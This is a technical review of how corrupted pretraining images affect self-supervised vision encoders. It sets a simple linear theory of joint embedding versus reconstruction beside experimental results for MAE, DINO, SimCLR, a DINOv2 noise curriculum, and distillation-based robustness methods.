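Supervised networks lost less accuracy than self-supervised ones when Zhong and colleagues distorted the pretraining images, which suggests that labels help. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* offers a mathematical explanation that also predicts when masked image modeling should do better or worse than joint embedding.

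### Signal, noise and the alignment of augmentation

The explanation is based on a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each image is a list of components. A small number $k$ of them carry the signal, which is everything a classifier needs, and the rest contain only noise. The encoder is linear and has exactly $k$ outputs, so it can keep the whole signal only if it ignores the noise completely.

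Training alters a corrupted picture $\tilde{x}$ at random:

$$\tau(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} + \theta + \alpha\gamma$$

Here $\theta$ is ordinary augmentation, and $\gamma$ is a new sample of the same kind of noise already in the data. The number $\alpha$ measures how well the augmentation is aligned with the noise. The augmentation adds none of this noise at $\alpha = 0$ and as much as the image already has at $\alpha = 1$.

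A supervised model predicts the label from the altered picture. For one noise component of variance $g$, with a large training set, the weight it learns is approximately

$$v = \frac{c}{(1+\alpha^2)\,g + t}$$

where $t$ is the variance that $\theta$ adds to the component and $c$ is the average product of noise and label over the $n$ training pictures. The noise has nothing to do with the labels, so $c$ differs from zero only by chance. If the labels are +1 and −1 and $g$ is 10, $c$ is typically about 0.32 with 100 pictures and 0.03 with 10,000. With enough pictures the weight on the noise therefore vanishes, even if $\alpha$ is 0. A large $\alpha$ also shrinks the weight, which helps when pictures are scarce.

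The label-free losses have no such chance correlation to average away. The reconstruction model, which stands for MAE and its relatives, has to recover $\tilde{x}$ from $\tau(\tilde{x})$. Its target includes the noise because no clean version exists. The joint-embedding model has to give two altered versions of $\tilde{x}$ similar features, while a constraint keeps the features varied and uncorrelated to prevent collapse. With more pictures, either model can better estimate how strong the noise is, but its loss still does not train it to discard the noise.

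### Thresholds with unlimited data

With unlimited data, each label-free model gives every component a score and keeps the $k$ components that score highest. If a component has variance $s$ in the data and augmentation adds variance $a$, the scores are

$$\text{joint embedding: } \frac{s}{s+a} \qquad\qquad \text{reconstruction: } \frac{s}{\sqrt{s+a}}$$

A joint-embedding objective scores a component by the share of its variance that two views of the same image have in common, regardless of the component's size. Reconstruction instead favors large components, because recovering them removes more of the squared error.

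Suppose each signal component has variance 4, and ordinary augmentation adds variance 1 to the signal and nothing to the noise. For joint embedding, the signal then scores $\delta = 4/5 = 0.8$, and a noise component of variance $g$ scores $g/(g + \alpha^2 g) = 1/(1+\alpha^2)$. Without alignment ($\alpha = 0$), the noise scores 1 because it is identical in both views and can be used to match them perfectly. The encoder therefore selects the noise over the signal. The signal scores higher only when $\alpha^2 > 0.25$, regardless of the noise variance.

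For reconstruction, squared scores are easier to compare. The signal's squared score is $\eta^2 = 16/5 = 3.2$ and the noise's is $g/(1+\alpha^2)$, so the signal scores higher when $\alpha^2$ is above $g/3.2 - 1$.

| Noise variance | $\alpha^2$ needed, joint embedding | $\alpha^2$ needed, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | None |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.125 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 30.25 |

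At a noise variance of 10, reconstruction needs added noise with about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise in the data, while joint embedding needs half. The two methods have the same threshold at a noise variance of 4, which equals the signal variance. In this example, reconstruction needs less added noise than joint embedding when the noise in the data is weaker than the signal, and more when it is stronger.

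The theory depends heavily on its assumptions. A real encoder has hundreds of features and may have room for both signal and noise. Real corruption also affects the same pixels as the content, and *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* acknowledges that its theory doesn't cover cases such as spatter, where corruption and content are intertwined. In the model, both views contain the complete noise pattern, but two crops of a photograph share noise only where they overlap, and rescaling changes even that part. Ordinary crops therefore probably give joint-embedding methods some protection that the model leaves out.

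Experiments with linear encoders on handwritten digits and three other datasets matched the predictions. These experiments mainly check the algebra, because the team added the noise in separate components, in line with the model's assumptions.

### MAE, DINO and BYOL on corrupted ImageNet pictures

*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* runs a harder test, using deep networks. It applies one fixed corruption to each training image, pretrains MAE, DINO and BYOL for 500 epochs, and measures accuracy with a linear probe. (The text describes the data as a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but the table's caption mentions only ImageNet.) The table gives accuracy in percent at the mildest and most severe levels of each corruption. The last column gives the share of accuracy lost between those levels, averaged over the three corruptions.

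| Method | Encoder | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Mean drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | 68.7 to 60.2 | 67.6 to 59.0 | 69.4 to 64.9 | 10.5 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 66.7 to 58.7 | 67.2 to 56.4 | 70.1 to 63.8 | 12.4 |
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | 64.9 to 46.8 | 61.6 to 44.8 | 64.1 to 51.3 | 25.1 |

MAE lost about twice as much as the two joint-embedding methods, as the theory predicts for strong noise. DINO is the better comparison for MAE because they share an architecture, which BYOL does not use. DINO led MAE by 4 to 6 points at the mildest level and by 13 to 14 at the most severe.

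The theory also predicts that reconstruction does better when the noise is weak, but MAE was behind at the mildest level of all three corruptions. Perhaps even that level is too strong, or perhaps MAE would be behind without any corruption, since a linear probe puts it at a disadvantage on clean images too. The study reports no clean-image accuracies that would settle this, and it did not fine-tune the encoders.

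DINO and BYOL train on blurred views, which could also explain part of the gap, because this augmentation resembles zoom blur and perhaps pixelation. Gaussian noise is a fairer test of the objective, since none of the three methods adds noise to its views. With Gaussian noise, MAE lost 27.3% of its accuracy and DINO lost 12.7%. But blurring one view removes some of its noise, which may be enough to make the noise pattern a poor cue for matching views.

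### Matching noise on CIFAR-10

The ImageNet experiment had no supervised network. On CIFAR-10, *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* compared SimCLR with supervised training, using a ResNet-50 and the same augmentations for both. SimCLR lost accuracy much faster as the corruption became more severe. Under fog and frost, supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to about 40%.

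Since architecture and augmentation were the same, the difference must come from how the two networks used labels. Supervised training used them to shape the whole encoder, while SimCLR used them only for the linear probe. When every training picture contains fog, features learned without labels can capture the fog along with the rest of the picture. This is nearly the opposite of the argument that label-free features should be more robust because they capture more of a picture.

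If misaligned augmentation is the cause, adding the same type of corruption to the augmentations should help. The team tested this by adding corruption at two mild strengths when pretraining on images at each of the five severities, then testing on images with the same corruption as the training set. The largest gains came with fog, where VICReg's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 70.9% at the highest severity and SimCLR's rose from 49.0% to 67.1% at the second-highest. The added corruption was weaker than the corruption in the data, so the two strengths don't have to match exactly.

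The gains were less consistent across all combinations of corruption and severity. Added corruption improved SimCLR in 67.5% of 80 combinations, but SimCLR did best without it under spatter and brightness. VICReg and BYOL, which the team tested on only four corruptions, improved in 85% and 60% of combinations. If the team counted a combination as improved whenever either strength of added corruption beat none, chance alone would produce about 67%, because two of the three settings add corruption. The size of the gains under fog is therefore better evidence than these percentages.

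The added corruption also helped when the test images were clean, in 68.75% of combinations for SimCLR and 85% for VICReg and BYOL, so the gains don't come only from training on the test corruption. The remedy requires knowing what kind of corruption the data contain and being able to simulate it.

### From denoised to noisy pictures

Lu and colleagues tried a method for pretraining on collections that contain only noisy images. They first train a denoiser, Neighbor2Neighbor, on the noisy images themselves. It builds two smaller images from neighboring pixels of one noisy image and learns to predict one from the other. Neighboring pixels show almost the same scene but have different noise, so the best prediction is close to the clean scene.

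DINOv2 then trains on the denoised images before switching to the noisy ones, with the learning rate and other schedules reset at the switch. Lu and colleagues call this order a noise curriculum. As in *FastDINOv2*, the noise comes last, but here clean images are never available. The finished encoder processes noisy images directly, so the denoiser is used only during pretraining.

For very noisy data they added a second component. They freeze a copy of the DINOv2 teacher at the end of the denoised stage, and during the noisy stage the student has to match this frozen teacher as well as the usual one:

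$$L = L_{\mathrm{DINOv2}}(x) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{match}}\left(T_{\mathrm{frozen}}(x_{\mathrm{dn}}),\, S(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the noisy picture, $x_{\mathrm{dn}}$ its denoised version, $S$ the student and $L_{\mathrm{match}}$ the sum of DINOv2's image-level and patch-level losses. In the linear model's terms, the noise now appears in only one of the two views the student has to match, so it is useless as a cue.

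The table shows ImageNet linear-probe accuracy for ViT-B encoders at two strengths of Gaussian noise. A standard deviation of 255 equals the full brightness range of an image, and people can hardly recognize many images with this much noise. For comparison, DINOv2 reached 79.0% when both training and test images were clean.

| Pretraining on noisy pictures | Noise 100, noisy test (%) | Noise 100, clean test (%) | Noise 255, noisy test (%) | Noise 255, clean test (%) |
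|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| Noise curriculum | 70.9 | 74.3 | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| Curriculum and frozen teacher | 72.1 | 75.2 | 55.8 | 65.6 |
| Denoised pictures throughout | 73.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 64.1 |

The encoder in the last row was trained only on denoised images, and it needs the denoiser for the noisy test too. At the weaker noise level, the curriculum alone gained only 0.2 points over ordinary DINOv2. With the frozen teacher, the gains on noisy images were 1.4 and 4.8 points. A second table in the paper lists slightly lower accuracies for this method (71.5% and 54.9%), which would reduce the gains to 0.8 and 3.9 points.

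The frozen teacher also required extra training. Every encoder in the table was trained for 100 epochs, but the frozen teacher continued training on denoised images for 70 epochs after its training split from the encoder's. This affects the comparison because longer training also helps ordinary DINOv2. On a 100-class subset with the stronger noise, the curriculum with a frozen teacher led DINOv2 by 18.8 points after 200 epochs, 4.9 after 500 and 2.8 after 1,000. Lu and colleagues describe the method as a way to reach the same accuracy in roughly half the training time, and their results support that claim better than a claim of a large, permanent gain.

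Even with longer training, noisy data led to lower accuracy than clean data. With the weaker noise, DINOv2 reached 71.6% on the subset after 1,000 epochs, compared with 81.4% for clean data. Part of this gap is unavoidable because noise destroys some of the information in the test pictures. But the encoder scored only 74.6% on clean test pictures, so learning from noisy pictures had also made it worse at recognizing clean ones.

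On clean test images, the curriculum or its version with the frozen teacher beat training on denoised images in four of five settings. Lu and colleagues suspect that the denoiser removes useful detail along with the noise.

They also tried the curriculum without the frozen teacher on other self-supervised methods, using the 100-class subset and the weaker noise. It raised accuracy by 0.9 points for SimSiam, 2.1 for SimCLR, 3.1 for MoCo v3, 4.2 for DINO, 5.8 for iBOT and 12.7 for DINOv2. The DINOv2 gain is from a 200-epoch run and fell to 2.0 points after 1,000 epochs, so part of the difference between methods may reflect how quickly each one learns. The comparison didn't include MAE, which the linear model predicts should suffer most from strong noise.

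The frozen teacher helps only if it comes from the same training run as the student. With a teacher from a separate run on the same denoised pictures, the gain nearly disappeared, and giving that teacher more weight made accuracy worse than with the curriculum alone. This makes sense because the outputs of DINO-family methods have no fixed meaning. Output 50 may respond to fur in one run and to water in another, so training the student to match another run's outputs disrupts what it has learned.

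Lu and colleagues tested Gaussian, shot and speckle noise, all of which vary from pixel to pixel. A denoiser that relies on differences between neighboring pixels is unlikely to remove fog or blur, because they affect neighboring pixels in similar ways. Lu and colleagues list the need for a reasonably good denoiser as a limitation.

### Clean targets for distorted pictures

Clean pictures often exist, but not for the task at hand. A hospital with blurred scans can still use an encoder trained on millions of sharp photographs. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) starts with two copies of a DINO vision transformer, a teacher and a student. In the distillation stage, which uses no labels, the teacher stays frozen and processes clean pictures, while the student processes distorted versions of the same pictures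 and learns to reproduce the teacher's features.

The student's loss has three parts:

$$L = \lVert h_S - h_T \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \lVert h_S^p - h_T^p \rVert^2 + 50\, L_{\mathrm{attn}}$$

The first compares the features that summarize the whole picture, and the second compares the features of each of the $P$ patches. The third, $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$, measures how differently the two networks distribute attention over the patches when they form the summary. Its values are small, which is why it has a factor of 50.

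Alexis and colleagues trained the student for 25 epochs on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on labeled distorted pictures and tested it on the same distortion. They compared it with the original DINO encoder, fine-tuned the same way but without the distillation stage, and with Contrastive Inversion, an earlier method that adapts a CLIP ResNet-101 to distorted pictures. Masking here means blanking individual pixels at random, not whole patches as in MAE.

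| Distortion | Fine-tuning only (%) | Contrastive Inversion (%) | Distillation, then fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels masked | 82.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| 90% of pixels masked | 78.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 87.5 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 82.6 | 77.5 | 84.6 |
| Moderate blur | 87.5 | 84.7 | 89.1 |
| Strong blur | 80.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Distillation improved on fine-tuning alone by 1.3 to 3.9 points. Both networks started from the same DINO encoder, so the table shows how much one more label-free stage helps, not how training with labels compares to training without them. That stage also gave the student 25 extra epochs on distorted images. A control with the same number of epochs but no clean targets would show how much of the gain comes from the targets.

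The gains were larger on some new datasets. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labeled training images, accuracy with 90% of the pixels masked rose from 69.5% to 91.0%. On tissue scans with the same masking, it rose from 56.2% to 76.0%. The advantage on ImageNet was also greatest when the team fine-tuned with few labels. This fits the linear model, in which supervised learning can overcome noise only with enough labels.

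Most of the benefit came from matching the summary of the whole image. Adding the patch and attention losses raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. The main drawback is that each student learns to handle only one type of distortion. Alexis and colleagues leave unknown or mixed distortions to future work.

A clean target doesn't help in every design. *PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) trained an encoder, the student, from scratch to predict a teacher's features for the hidden patches of a picture. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student, so it was still learning too. The table shows the effect of corrupting the student's input with random color changes, blur and noise in half of the cases. The segmentation score measures how well the model labels every pixel of a scene.

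| Student's input | First target | Second target | Segmentation | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | None | 66.2 | 73.7 |
| Corrupted | Clean | None | 65.4 | 74.3 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted differently | None | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted in the same way | Clean | 67.8 | 74.8 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted differently | Clean | 69.2 | 75.8 |

Predicting clean features directly from a corrupted input slightly lowered the segmentation score. The encoder improved when it first predicted the features of a corrupted view and a small second network then converted that prediction into clean features. Yamada and Tsai suggest that without the second network, a single predictor has to fill in the hidden content and undo the corruption at the same time. The student network used by Alexis and colleagues had an easier task, since it received the whole distorted image and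 learned from a teacher network that was already trained.
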